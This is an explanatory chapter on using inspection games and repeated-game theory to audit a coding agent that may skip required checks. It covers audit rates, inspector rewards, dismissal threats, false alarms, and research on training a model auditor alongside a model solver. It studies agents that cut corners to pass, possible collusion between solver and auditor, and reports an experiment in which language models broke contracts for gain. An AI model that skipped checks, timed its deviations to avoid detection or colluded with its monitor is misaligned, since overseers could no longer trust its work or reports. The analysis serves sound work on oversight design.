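Under the other restriction, the company can commit to payments but not to inspection probabilities, so it must be willing to inspect when the time comes. Random inspection is credible only if the payment for uninspected work equals the cost of an inspection plus the expected payment after it. In the running example, suppose the company does the audits itself at a cost of 1 each. It could pay 9 for uninspected work, 8 after a clean audit and nothing after a flag. If the agent complies, an audit saves the company 1 in fees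 and costs it 1, so it is willing to audit half of the tasks. At that rate, the agent expects 4.5 whether it runs the checks or skips them, so compliance is an equilibrium.

The lower fee after a clean audit covers the cost of the audit, so this scheme works even if the company never catches a violation. It costs the company 9 per task, compared with 8.5 if the company could commit to auditing half of the tasks at a flat fee of 8. The company also needs to know its audit cost fairly accurately. If an audit really cost 1.20, the company would never audit, and the agent would find out.

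Random inspection can still save money under either restriction. In a numerical example by Garbuz and colleagues, the cheapest contract without randomness costs 6.6. Random inspection lowers this to 6.375 with the cap on payments after inspection, and to 6.315 without commitment to inspection probabilities.

### Paying the inspector differently

The formula x = k/(dr) suggests a more direct remedy, which is to raise the reward for a catch. Raising it from 10 to 100 lowers the equilibrium violation rate from 20% to 2%. The company still pays the inspector an average of 0.5 per task, because catches become rarer as the reward grows. Cheaper or more accurate audits also lower the violation rate.

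Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with 200 people in a similar theft game. Stronger rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also increased inspection, which it does not. This departure from the theory helps a designer, since both effects favour compliance.

High rewards cause a problem when audits sometimes find violations that did not happen. If 1% of audits of compliant work wrongly report a violation, a reward of 100 covers the cost of auditing even when the agent never deviates. The inspector then audits everything, and the agent complies but still receives undeserved sanctions.

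An inspector paid per catch also has no incentive to end violations. Suppose it sets its audit rate first and the agent adapts. If it audits just under 50% of tasks, the agent still skips the checks on every task and the inspector earns nearly 2 per task, but if it audits just over 50%, the agent complies and the inspector loses money.

Paying for a low number of catches doesn't solve this. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that sees how many offenders its monitor detects but not how hard the monitor works or how much misbehaviour there is. When several levels of monitoring lead to the same observed outcome, the authority can induce only the lowest of them. In the running example, a report of no catches could come from an inspector that audits 60% of tasks or from one that audits none. In the same model, a higher expected punishment can reduce deterrence, because it lowers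 the maximum level of monitoring the authority can induce.

The company can avoid this ambiguity by planting violations. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2012 result by David Rahman that occasional, deliberately induced violations can keep a monitor honest. If 20% of the tasks in the inspector's queue contain a planted violation, the inspector breaks even on auditing although the agent always complies. With a reward of 100 per catch, 2% is enough. The planted violations must look like real ones, or the inspector will learn to audit only the planted ones.

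Agarwal and colleagues also propose a scheme for cases where judging an answer thoroughly takes a lot of resources. An AI auditor screens every answer and flags suspicious ones for a judge, such as a human or a more elaborate evaluation procedure. The judge also reviews a random share of the unflagged answers, which neither AI system can predict. If the judge finds an error that the auditor didn't flag, both the auditor and the system that produced the answer can lose reward, so the auditor takes a risk by letting errors through. The scheme doesn't guarantee deterrence, which also depends on the size of the penalty and on how much more often errors reach the judge than correct answers do. Agarwal and colleagues report no experiment with it.

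### Changing the rewards over time

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* treats the agent and the inspector as two language models that learn at the same time. The solver answers a prompt and is aligned with probability p_align. The auditor challenges the answer with probability p_audit. The solver receives r_A if it is aligned or escapes an audit and r_M if an audit exposes it. It also gains Ω whenever it misaligns, for example because earlier training rewarded persuasive but wrong answers. The auditor earns r_catch for exposing a misaligned answer, loses r_fp for challenging an aligned one and pays r_audit for every audit. If audits always reveal the truth, the mixed equilibrium is

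p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

The solver's penalty appears only in the second formula, so the penalty paradox recurs here, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. Their extension to imperfect audits reproduces the 80% compliance and 50% auditing of the running example. It also shows the effect of r_fp, which the example set at zero. If a company penalized its inspector 2 for every audit that found nothing, perhaps to save money, violations would rise from 20% to 50%.

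Learning systems do not reliably settle into the equilibrium. Two models that adapt to each other can cycle around it, as Rauhut and Junker's simulated players did. A principal would in any case prefer a point outside it, where the solver is aligned and audits are very rare. Agarwal and colleagues argue that changing the rewards during training can hold the models near that point, because models adjust gradually rather than jumping to their best response.

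Their controller treats this as a bandit problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly picks one of several options and learns only how well the chosen option did. The options are eight reward profiles. One pays the solver more for abstaining, another raises its penalty for exposed errors, and others make the auditor bolder or more cautious. Each round has four steps:

1. The controller picks a profile.
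2. The solver trains under it for 75 steps with the auditor held fixed, and then the auditor trains for 75 steps with the solver held fixed.
3. The researchers score the pair on problems held out from training. A correct answer that the auditor leaves alone counts 1, an exposed error 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false accusation −0.3 and an undetected error −1.
4. The controller updates its estimate for that profile, giving recent rounds more weight. It then draws a random score for each profile around its estimate, with a wider spread for less-tried profiles, and picks the highest.

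The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor then either abstained or wrote a single test that should fail if the program had a bug. Each run lasted 80 rounds, and all runs had the same total number of training steps. Agarwal and colleagues call an incorrect program a hallucination and report hallucinations as a share of all samples, including abstentions. The rate before training was about 62%.

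| Training run | Hallucinations on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Solver and auditor, controller changes the rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver alone, no reward for abstaining | 62.2% |
| Solver alone, reward of 0.1 for abstaining | 1.0% |

The headline 52% reduction compares the controller's run with the run that used fixed default rewards. The last row has the lowest rate because that model abstained on 97.5% of samples. It abstained this often because only the solver was trained and it was rewarded for abstaining. Without that reward, the solver trained alone kept answering and was wrong roughly as often as before.

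On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming tasks, the controller's model had a hallucination rate of 56.75%, which was 32% lower than the 84% rate of the model trained with rewards of 0 or 1. But the controller's model also solved fewer problems, because it abstained much more, and by the researchers' own scoring it did worse on this set than the original model. Its abstentions were well chosen, though. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed on 99% of the problems it would have declined, compared with 85% of all problems.

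Under the fixed default rewards, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the paradox, in which the auditor had less reason to inspect as the solver improved. That can't be the whole explanation, since nearly 60% of the solver's held-out samples were still wrong at the end. The default rewards also took 1 point from the auditor for a false positive and 2 for an invalid test, while abstaining carried no penalty. A weak auditor may therefore have abstained because it was bad at finding errors.

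The 52% also makes the case for adaptive control look clearer than it is. Over the 80 rounds, the controller chose each of the eight profiles between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates for them were almost equal. The comparison doesn't include a run that rotated through the profiles at random, so we can't tell whether the controller's choices mattered or whether variety alone was enough. Each result also comes from a single training run.

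In this experiment, a wrong program may reflect a lack of ability, and the solver improved largely by declining problems it would have failed. The agent in the running example, by contrast, is able to run the checks it skips. The researchers also based the rewards on reference tests that showed whether each program was correct, which is evidence a company often lacks.

The experiment covers single answers by models that are still being trained. It does not test a deployed agent that takes a long series of actions, remembers earlier audits or could lose future work. It also does not test whether a solver and an auditor built from the same model would collude.

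## Working out when repeated dealing sustains compliance

Suppose the company keeps sending the agent tasks until it flags one, then withholds the payment for that task and never hires the agent again. Under this trigger strategy, an agent that skips the checks risks losing all its future work as well as the payment of 8 for the current task. As before, the company never flags compliant work.

### The condition for repeated tasks

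An agent that always runs the checks earns 4 on every task, so its continuation value is

V = 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ)

On any given task it has two choices:

- If it runs the checks, it earns 4 now and keeps its place. This is worth 4 + δV.
- If it skips them this once, it earns 6, loses S with probability p, and keeps its place with probability 1 − p. This is worth 6 − pS + (1 − p)δV.

Running the checks is at least as good when

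g ≤ p(S + δV)

The one-shot condition is the special case δ = 0. With p = 0.1 and S = 8, compliance requires δV to be at least 12, so δ must be at least 0.75. If δ reflects only the chance that the work ends, the agent can expect 1/(1 − δ) tasks, counting the current one. A δ of 0.75 then corresponds to four expected tasks, which a coding agent in daily use would easily exceed, provided it gives later tasks any weight at all.

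The table shows the audit rate that makes the two choices equal, first when the company also withholds the fee and then when dismissal is the only penalty.

| Discount factor (δ) | Value of future work (δV) | Audit rate if the agent loses the fee and its place | Audit rate if it loses only its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | impossible |
| 0.5 | 4 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 12 | 20% | 33% |
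| 0.9 | 36 | 9.1% | 11.1% |
| 0.99 | 396 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

At δ = 0.9, the company needs a detection probability of only about 4.5%. If each audit costs 1, auditing costs 0.09 per task, compared with 0.50 in the one-shot case. The company still has to carry out those audits, and the lower rate doesn't remove the commitment problem of the inspection game.

The condition must also hold for the task on which the agent could gain most by cutting corners. With δ at 0.9 and audits at 20%, the expected loss from a deviation is 0.1 × 44 = 4.4, so a task on which the agent could gain 5 would break the arrangement, even if it works well on ordinary tasks.

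### Why it is enough to check one deviation

The comparison above covers an agent that skips the checks once and then resumes them. The agent could follow many other plans, such as skipping every time or on every third task, but the one-shot deviation principle means they don't all need to be tested. When players discount the future, a strategy is optimal if no single departure from it, followed by a return to it, ever makes the player better off. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, uses the principle to test for subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is an equilibrium after every possible history, including those that contain a deviation.

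In the example, an agent that skips the checks every time earns 5.2 per task on average and survives each task with probability 0.9, so its total is 5.2/(1 − 0.9δ). At δ = 0.75 this total is 16, the same as for permanent compliance. At δ = 0.9 it is 27.4, compared with 40 for compliance.

The test must hold at every position the agent could reach, not only at the start. The shrinking deposit described earlier passes while the deposit is full but fails after the first flag, when the next penalty is only 18. The test also applies to the company, which must be willing to dismiss the agent once it has flagged a task.

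### What folk theorems do and do not establish

Folk theorems are general results about which outcomes repetition can sustain. In a version James Friedman proved in 1971, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than some equilibrium of the single-round game. They do so by threatening to play that equilibrium forever after any deviation.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, allow harsher threats and show that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above their minimax values. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. With three or more players, the result needs a further condition, because players who carry out a punishment may need a reward for doing so.

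In the running example, the agent can always decline work, so its minimax value is 0, and dismissal leaves it with that value. Manea presents Dilip Abreu's 1988 result that the worst equilibrium punishment can support any outcome that some other punishment can support. So if δ is below 0.75, no other threat to the agent's future work will secure full compliance at the present pay and audit rate.

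The parties may not cooperate even when repeated dealing makes cooperation an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. When the discount factor δ is below 1/2, permanent defection is the only equilibrium. When δ reaches 1/2, cooperation also becomes an equilibrium, but permanent defection remains one.

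The company and its agent can get stuck in the same way. Suppose checked work is worth 12 to the company and unchecked work is worth 5, because some of it contains faults that surface later. If the company expects the agent to skip the checks, hiring it brings in 5 and costs 7.2 on average after withheld fees, so the company doesn't hire. If the agent is given a single task and expects no more work from the company, it skips the checks, as it would under the one-shot contract. These expectations support each other at any discount factor.

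There are also many cooperative equilibria, which divide the gains differently. At δ = 0.9 and a 20% audit rate, the agent complies for any pay of at least 5.60. If the company pays only because it would otherwise lose the agent, it will honour any pay up to 10.80 (audit costs excluded). Any pay from 5.60 to 10.80 is therefore an equilibrium. The theory gives no reason to expect the parties to settle on one without an explicit agreement, so a designer should announce the rule and the pay in advance.

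The theorems above also assume that players see each other's past actions, but the company sees only flags. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work by Radner, Myerson and Maskin showing that when actions are hidden and outcomes depend partly on chance, even almost perfectly patient players may be unable to sustain what perfectly patient players could. The running example avoids this loss only because compliant work never produces a flag.

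### The threshold when every breach is public

Sajja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, derive a threshold for AI agents that negotiate and carry out contracts in ordinary language. Two agents play the same contract over and over. For each of them,

- R is the payoff from one round when both comply,
- T is the payoff from the most profitable violation while the other complies, and
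- P is the payoff when both violate.

Both comply until either breaks the contract, and then both violate it forever. An agent gains nothing by deviating if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The two agents may have different thresholds, and the contract holds only if δ reaches the higher one. The same formula applies to a buyer and seller in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026). The seller earns 3 from a high-quality sale and 4 from a low-quality one, but after a low-quality sale the buyer boycotts the seller forever, leaving it with 0. The seller's threshold is therefore (4 − 3)/(4 − 0) = 1/4.

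Sajja and colleagues assume that monitoring is public and certain, so both sides learn of every violation at the end of the round. Applied to the coding agent with dismissal as the only penalty, the formula gives (6 − 4)/(6 − 0) = 1/3. But the company detects only one deviation in ten. With a detection probability of p, the threshold becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + p(R − P))

which is 2/2.4, or 0.83. In terms of expected length, the relationship has to last six tasks instead of one and a half. The formula for public breaches thus understates the patience required when breaches are hard to see.

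It fits the company's side better, since a provider always notices when a customer fails to pay. If the company refuses to pay once, it gets 12 instead of 4 and then loses the agent, so its threshold is (12 − 4)/(12 − 0) = 2/3. If all breaches were public, the company would be the party more likely to break the deal.

### Dismissal without proof

The last column of the first table matters most when the company can't prove a violation. If its only evidence is a session log on its own server, it can't enforce forfeiture of the fee, but it can stop sending work without anyone's permission. At δ = 0.9, the threat of dismissal alone is enough to sustain compliance if the company audits 11.1% of tasks.

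The two penalties can also require different standards of evidence. Suppose an audit of a deviating task yields proof that would hold up in court half the time but convinces the company 90% of the time. The company withholds the fee when it has proof and dismisses the agent when it is convinced. The expected loss is a × (0.5 × 8 + 0.9 × 36) = 36.4a, so auditing 5.5% of tasks is enough. That rate is about two fifths lower than it would be if dismissal also required proof.

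Such an arrangement is a relational contract, so the value of the relationship limits what each side can credibly promise to pay, as Halac (2012) points out in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*. At a δ of 0.9, the company's future with the agent is worth 9 × 4 = 36, so its promise to pay 8 is credible, but a promised bonus of 50 would not be.

When evidence of a violation can't be proved, the company can invent a flag and keep the fee. In *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003), Jonathan Levin found that when only the principal can judge performance, the best relational contracts end the relationship after poor performance. The company also loses something when the relationship ends, so it has less reason to lie than if it could pocket a deduction.

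That safeguard weakens if the company can immediately replace the agent with an equally good one. The company then loses nothing if the relationship ends, and it saves 8 by inventing a flag. Halac studies a principal who alone knows how good its alternatives are. If that principal has the bargaining power, it wants to understate its alternatives so that its promises look credible, and then break those promises. A provider therefore has reason to doubt a customer who insists that it depends on this one agent.

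The provider must also believe that the company will carry out its threat. After a flag, the company may want to forgive the agent, since checked work would bring it 4 on every future task. If the provider expects forgiveness, the agent risks only the fee, and 0.8 is too little to deter it. Fudenberg and Maskin make the general point that those who punish need their own reason to do so.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* works this out for a helper who withdraws support from someone who has stopped working. The helper earns 1 per round while it withholds support. If it relented, it would earn 2 once and nothing afterwards, because the other player would then stop working for good. Withholding support is therefore worthwhile only if δ is at least 1/2. The company's position is similar if it expects a forgiven agent to skip the checks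 again.

The company has more reason to forgive skipped checks when unchecked work is fairly good. If unchecked work were worth 8 to the company instead of 5, the company would profit from hiring even an agent it expected to skip every check, since it pays such an agent only 7.2 on average. Its threat of dismissal would then not be credible unless it had a better agent to switch to.

A shorter punishment can reduce the loss from carrying out the threat. At δ = 0.9 and the current 20% audit rate, suspending the agent for four tasks and then rehiring it removes enough future income to deter a deviation.

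### Why the agent must earn more inside the relationship

Dismissal deters an agent only if it leaves the agent worse off. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, built a theory of unemployment on this point. Their workers choose between effort, at a cost e, and shirking, which an employer detects at a rate q. With V_E for the value of having a job and V_U for the value of being unemployed, workers exert effort only if

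q(V_E − V_U) ≥ e

If dismissed workers could find an equal job at once, they would lose nothing by being dismissed, and everyone would shirk. Each firm therefore tries to pay more than the going wage. When all firms do this, wages rise, firms hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly for workers. Firms dismiss shirkers instead of cutting their pay, because a worker on lower pay would have even less to lose and would shirk again.

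The wage must be higher if effort is more burdensome, detection is less likely, or the worker is less patient or has better alternatives to the job. It must also be higher if the worker is likely to leave soon for other reasons. For example, a company might plan to replace its coding agent with a newer model next month, which would lower δ.

In the running example, V so far assumes that a dismissed agent earns nothing. If it could earn an amount m per task elsewhere, the condition would be

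g ≤ p(S + δ(4 − m)/(1 − δ))

At δ = 0.9 and a 20% audit rate, this holds only if m is at most about 2.67. If the agent could earn 4 elsewhere, the prospect of losing future work would no longer deter violations, and the company would again have to audit half of all tasks.

A rent is the amount an agent earns above what it could get elsewhere. The company can pay a rent or inspect more. The table shows the lowest pay that secures compliance at δ = 0.9 if the agent earns nothing elsewhere and forfeits its whole payment after a flag.

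| Audit rate | Lowest pay per task | Rent per task |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 0 |
| 40% | 4.60 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 5.60 | 1.60 |
| 10% | 7.60 | 3.60 |
| 4% | 13.60 | 9.60 |

The rent is zero when the company audits everything, because the expected loss is then half of the payment of 4, or 2, which is enough to satisfy the one-shot condition. The best combination of audit rate and pay depends on what an audit costs. If an audit costs 10, the company does best by auditing 20% of tasks and paying 5.60. If it costs 1, the company does best by auditing about 63% of tasks and paying 4.23.

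A deposit can replace part of the rent, since it also gives the agent something to lose. Akerlof and Katz consider employment without such up-front bonds and find that, in a variety of stylized cases, paying a wage premium costs the firm less than tolerating shirking early in the contract.

A provider's outside earnings are harder to work out than a worker's. A worker usually holds one job at a time, so a new job makes up for the loss of the old one. A provider with spare computing capacity could have served a new customer alongside the old one, so it loses its whole margin on the customer that leaves. But if its capacity is fully booked and other customers are waiting, one of them takes the freed capacity and the provider loses almost nothing.

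A provider could also return under another name. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, dismissal carries no stigma because all workers are alike, so the only penalty is the wait for the next job. A relabelled agent wouldn't even have to wait. Su notes that earlier contract models for AI cover a single task or service, and that none uses the continuation of an agent's identity as an incentive. The company's threat of exclusion depends on that continuity, because it can't exclude an agent it doesn't recognise.

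### When both sides know the last task

Suppose δ is 0.9, the audit rate is 20%, and both parties know that the twentieth task is the last. On that task the agent has no future work to lose, so it skips the checks and earns 5.2 on average. The company foresees this and doesn't hire it for that task, since unchecked work is worth less than it costs. The nineteenth task is then effectively the last, so the same argument applies to it and, in turn, to every earlier task. The company therefore never hires the agent.

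The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this the chainstore paradox. A longer series doesn't help, because a thousand tasks unravel in the same way as twenty. An indefinite relationship keeps going because no task is certain to be the last.

The result changes if the company commits to hiring and paying the agent until it flags a task. The last task is then worth 5.2 to the agent even though it will skip the checks, so it has something to lose on earlier tasks. The agent runs the checks whenever the discounted value of the remaining tasks is at least 12.

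| Tasks left after the current one | Discounted value to the agent | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Skip the checks |
| 1 | 4.7 | Skip the checks |
| 2 | 8.5 | Skip the checks |
| 3 | 11.5 | Skip the checks |
| 4 | 14.0 | Run the checks |

The agent runs the checks on the first sixteen tasks and skips them on the last four. Leaving aside discounting and audit costs, the company earns 64 on the first sixteen and expects to lose about 7.6 on the last four. It is far better off than if it had never hired the agent, but after the sixteenth task it would prefer to stop. If it were free to do so, the unravelling would start again from there. A contractual fee for ending the series without a flag would deter the company from stopping if the fee were larger than the 7.6 it could save.

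Uncertainty about the agent can have the same effect as a binding promise. Suppose the company thinks the agent may always run the checks, perhaps because its developer trained it to. Hiring on the last task brings the company 4 if the agent is reliable in this way and −2.2 if it isn't, so the company hires whenever it puts the probability that the agent is reliable above about 36%. A calculating agent can then keep being hired through the last task by behaving like a reliable one, and it has reason to comply on the first sixteen tasks. If the company flags a later task, it knows the agent is the calculating kind and can dismiss it without regret.

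Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson developed this type of explanation in the early 1980s. Much smaller doubts can be enough in a long series of dealings. Fudenberg and Maskin caution that a theorist can support every outcome that an infinitely repeated game allows by varying the assumed kind of "irrational" player. The explanation is therefore only as reliable as the evidence about how real agents behave when they have nothing to gain.

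Sajja and colleagues describe another way to get compliance, which applies to an agent that makes a plan and sticks to it even when deviating would later benefit it. If the other party can see the plan before agreeing, an agent that plans to cheat gets no contract, so it does better by planning to comply, even for a single task. The other party might learn the plan from the agent's past conduct or by simulating the agent. The argument fails when the cheating is mild enough that the other party would still agree, as the company would if unchecked work were worth 8 to it.

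A more ordinary remedy is a deposit of 12 that the company returns after the twentieth task. Together, the deposit and the fee satisfy the one-shot condition on the last task. But the company then moves last and may keep the money.

Language models often keep a contract even when told to maximise their own payoff. Sajja and colleagues gave three models this instruction and had them act as customers under 180 catering contracts. Under each contract, the customer made six payments and received a delivery after each of the first five. The supplier was a program that honoured the contract until the customer broke it. Claude Opus 5 broke the contract in 27% of games, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 44% and GPT-5.6-Sol in 90%. GPT-5.6-Sol typically paid until it had all the goods and then withheld the last payment.

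As suppliers, the models broke between 16% and 42% of contracts with a customer that behaved in the same conditional way. In one case, Claude Opus 5 delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then deliberately stopped. Cooperation did not unravel from the start in these games, but the programmed partners would have kept trading with anyone who had complied so far, much like a company that has committed to keep paying.

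Models committed substantially fewer violations when they were warned in the prompt that they could lose future contracts by violating the current one, or when they were directly instructed not to be the first to break the contract. With such prompts, violation rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models had no future contracts to lose, so the experiment measured only their response to the warning.

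## Setting penalties when the evidence is noisy

So far we have assumed that the company never flags compliant work. Real audits can do so, for example when a rerun fails because the test server ran out of memory, or when an auditor overlooks the line in the log where the agent ran the linter. Suppose an audit flags a compliant task 10% of the time and, as before, a deviating task 50% of the time. If the company audits 20% of tasks, the false-alarm rate q is 0.02, and p, the probability that a deviating task is flagged, stays at 0.1.

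### The compliance condition with false alarms

A flag still costs the agent its payment and its place, whether or not it deserved the flag. On any given task,

- running the checks is worth 4 − qS + (1 − q)δV, and
- skipping them once is worth 6 − pS + (1 − p)δV.

Running the checks is at least as good when

g ≤ (p − q)(S + δV)

False alarms also reduce V, because an agent that always complies now sometimes loses its fee and its future work:

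V = (4 − qS)/(1 − δ(1 − q))

With the example's numbers, false alarms raise the minimum δV needed for compliance from 12 to 17, and V becomes 3.84/(1 − 0.98δ). The required δ rises from 0.75 to about 0.83. At δ = 0.9 the agent still complies, but the value of its place, V, falls from 40 to 32.5. If δ is below 1 only because the work may end, about 17% of agents that never skip a check eventually lose their place to a false alarm. The lowest audit rate that secures compliance at δ = 0.9 rises from 9.1% to about 13%.

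If p = q, the right-hand side is zero whatever S and V are. A bonus B for every unflagged task doesn't help, since it adds only (p − q)B to the advantage of complying. An auditor can flag many tasks and still have p = q. If every flag comes from an unstable test server, for example, the company flags careful and careless work equally often, and those flags won't deter carelessness however long the relationship lasts.

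Patience also helps less when there are false alarms. A sufficiently patient agent would comply at any p above zero if there were none, but with them even a perfectly compliant agent lasts only 1/q = 50 tasks on average. An agent that doesn't discount expects 4/q − S in total from always complying and 6/p − S from always skipping, so it complies only if p/q is at least 6/4, meaning that a flag is at least 1.5 times as likely after a deviation as after compliance. Doubling the number of audits doesn't change this ratio, because it doubles both p and q.

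### Why penalties fall on compliant agents

If the scheme works and the agent always runs the checks, every flag is a false alarm, and the company can work this out. But waiving the penalty would remove the deterrent here too, so the company has to penalize work that it believes was compliant.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel in which each firm sees the market price but not what its rivals produce. A low price could mean that a rival sold more than its quota, or only that demand was weak. The firms cooperate while the price stays above some level and compete hard for a while after it falls below that level. In equilibrium nobody cheats, yet price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. Without these price wars, each firm would have a reason to cheat.

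The cost to a compliant agent has a simple lower bound. A flag must cost it at least g/(p − q) = 25 to deter a deviation, and a compliant agent bears this loss with probability q. Its expected loss per task is therefore at least

qg/(p − q) = g/(p/q − 1)

which is 0.5 in the example, an eighth of what the agent earns by complying. This bound depends on how well the evidence separates the two kinds of conduct. More patience or more audits of the same quality don't lower it. Part of the loss is a transfer, since the company keeps the withheld fees; the rest is work that neither side benefits from.

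A compliant agent usually loses more under permanent dismissal than the bound. Deterring a violation takes a penalty of 25. The fee accounts for 8 of this, so lost future work has to account for the other 17. At δ = 0.9, dismissal takes away future work worth 29, which is more than deterrence requires. The table compares dismissal with the shortest suspension that still deters the agent.

| δ | V without false alarms | V with permanent dismissal | Shortest suspension that deters | V with that suspension |
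|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 26.7 | 23.0 | 12 tasks | 23.3 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 32.5 | 8 tasks | 34.8 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 55.7 | 6 tasks | 69.8 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 129 | 6 tasks | 344 |

The choice between a short suspension and permanent dismissal hardly matters for an impatient agent, and at the threshold of 0.83 only permanent dismissal is enough. With a patient agent, permanent dismissal wastes about two thirds of the relationship. The company also benefits from keeping the suspension short, unless it can immediately replace the agent with an equally good one.

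Milder penalties are not always better, though, because the company can often choose how much evidence it requires. Suppose auditors grade flags as weak or strong, and strong flags fall on 6% of deviating tasks and 0.5% of compliant ones, so the ratio is 12 instead of 5. If the company ignores weak flags and permanently dismisses the agent after a strong one, the agent still complies at δ = 0.9 and values its place at 37.9. Any suspension that applies to every flag and still deters the agent leaves it with at most 35.

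In 1986, Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti proved the general result for cartels. A blog post, *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), quotes Pearce's explanation that a milder punishment has to cover more outcomes to deter, and the additional outcomes distinguish good from bad behaviour less well. The best scheme therefore sends the players either back to the start of the best equilibrium or into the worst one. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) developed the theory for repeated games generally. For a designer, this means raising the standard of evidence first and shortening the penalty only once the evidence can't be improved.

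### Reviewing many tasks at once

A principal can also improve its evidence by waiting. One flag in one task is weak evidence, but ten flags in a hundred tasks are hard to explain by bad luck. Ariel Rubinstein and Menahem Yaari applied this idea to insurance in 1983. In their model, an insurer gives a discount to customers whose average claims stay close to what it would expect from a careful customer.

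Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, built it into what he called review strategies, for a principal who sees only whether each period brought a success or a failure:

1. For R periods, the principal pays the agreed reward whatever the results.
2. It then counts the successes. The agent passes if the count is no lower than efficient effort would produce on average, less a margin of error B.
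3. After a pass, a new review begins. After a failure, both sides fall back on the one-period equilibrium for M periods, and then a new review begins.

The margin B grows faster than the square root of R but more slowly than R. Random variation in the total grows only with the square root of R, so a diligent agent almost never fails a long review. An agent that slacks in a fixed share of periods falls short by an amount proportional to R, which eventually exceeds the margin. Radner proved that sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to the efficient outcome in this way. The arrangement needs no court, because if the principal withholds the reward in the middle of a review, the agent stops making an effort for the rest of the review and for a further penalty phase.

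Suppose the software company reviews its agent after every 100 tasks and dismisses it if it has raised six or more flags. If flags are independent across tasks, an agent that always skips the checks has about a 94% chance of failing the review, and one that always runs them has about a 1.5% chance. If a single flag meant dismissal, 87% of compliant agents would be dismissed within 100 tasks.

### An agent that knows its count

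The review is less safe than these two percentages suggest, because an agent that skips the checks on every task is the easiest to catch. Ignoring discounting, that agent gains 200 over the review period and raises its chance of failure by 93 percentage points, so a loss of about 216 deters it. Skipping the checks on one task gains 2, but it affects the result only if the other 99 tasks produce exactly five flags, which happens 3.4% of the time for an otherwise compliant agent. The chance of failure therefore rises by 0.27 percentage points, and deterring the agent from skipping that one task's checks takes a loss of about 730. An agent that skips the checks on a quarter of its tasks fails 21% of the time.

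The agent does better still if it knows how many flags it has received. Suppose it has one flag after 90 tasks. Nearly half of compliant agents have one flag or none at that point. If it skips the checks on all ten remaining tasks, it gains 20 and has a 0.16% chance of failing. An agent that receives its sixth flag on task 60 has already failed, so it has no reason to run the checks on the other 40.

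Radner recognised both problems. He suggested giving the agent a share of any successes above the quota, so that it keeps working once the quota is met, and making the penalty phase longer the further the agent falls short, so that it doesn't give up. In the running example, the company can use a simpler method to stop the agent from giving up, which is to end the review at the sixth flag.

Another remedy is to hide the number of flags from the agent. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships* (2024) shows that withholding feedback on past performance makes more outcomes achievable, because the agent can't time its deviations. The benefit is limited, because as players become more patient, the remaining inefficiency shrinks at the same rate, in powers of 1 − δ, whether or not the agent sees its results. Their *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (2025) extends the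 finding to review strategies based on private signals. The company would also have to pay every fee until the review and collect any forfeits at the end, because a missing payment would reveal a flag to the agent.

Reviews also postpone the penalty. Radner notes that reliable statistical evidence takes time to accumulate, so the threat weakens as the agent discounts the future more heavily. A loss 100 tasks away has 37% of the weight of an immediate loss at δ = 0.99, but only 0.003% at δ = 0.9. If δ is the chance of another task, a relationship with δ = 0.9 will almost certainly end before the first review. A 100-task review makes sense for an agent that handles thousands of tasks for the same customer under one identity.

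### How soon the agent should learn its results

Faster information can reduce the scope for cooperation. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) studies partners who can't see each other's effort. It separates three changes: a lower interest rate, which amounts to more patience; shorter periods during which actions stay fixed; and a shorter delay before accumulated information reaches the partners. With perfect monitoring, the three are equivalent. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always widens the scope for cooperation, but the other two changes narrow it if the interest rate is already small.

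A small change to the running example shows how delay can help. Suppose the company groups tasks in pairs, tells the agent nothing until both are finished, and imposes a penalty only if it has flagged both. A compliant agent is penalized with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. If the agent skips the checks on one of the two tasks, the probability rises by 0.0016 to 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, so a loss of 2/0.0016 = 1,250 deters the agent from skipping those checks. A compliant agent then expects to lose 0.0004 × 1,250 = 0.5 per pair, or 0.25 per task, half the lower bound when the company judges tasks one at a time.

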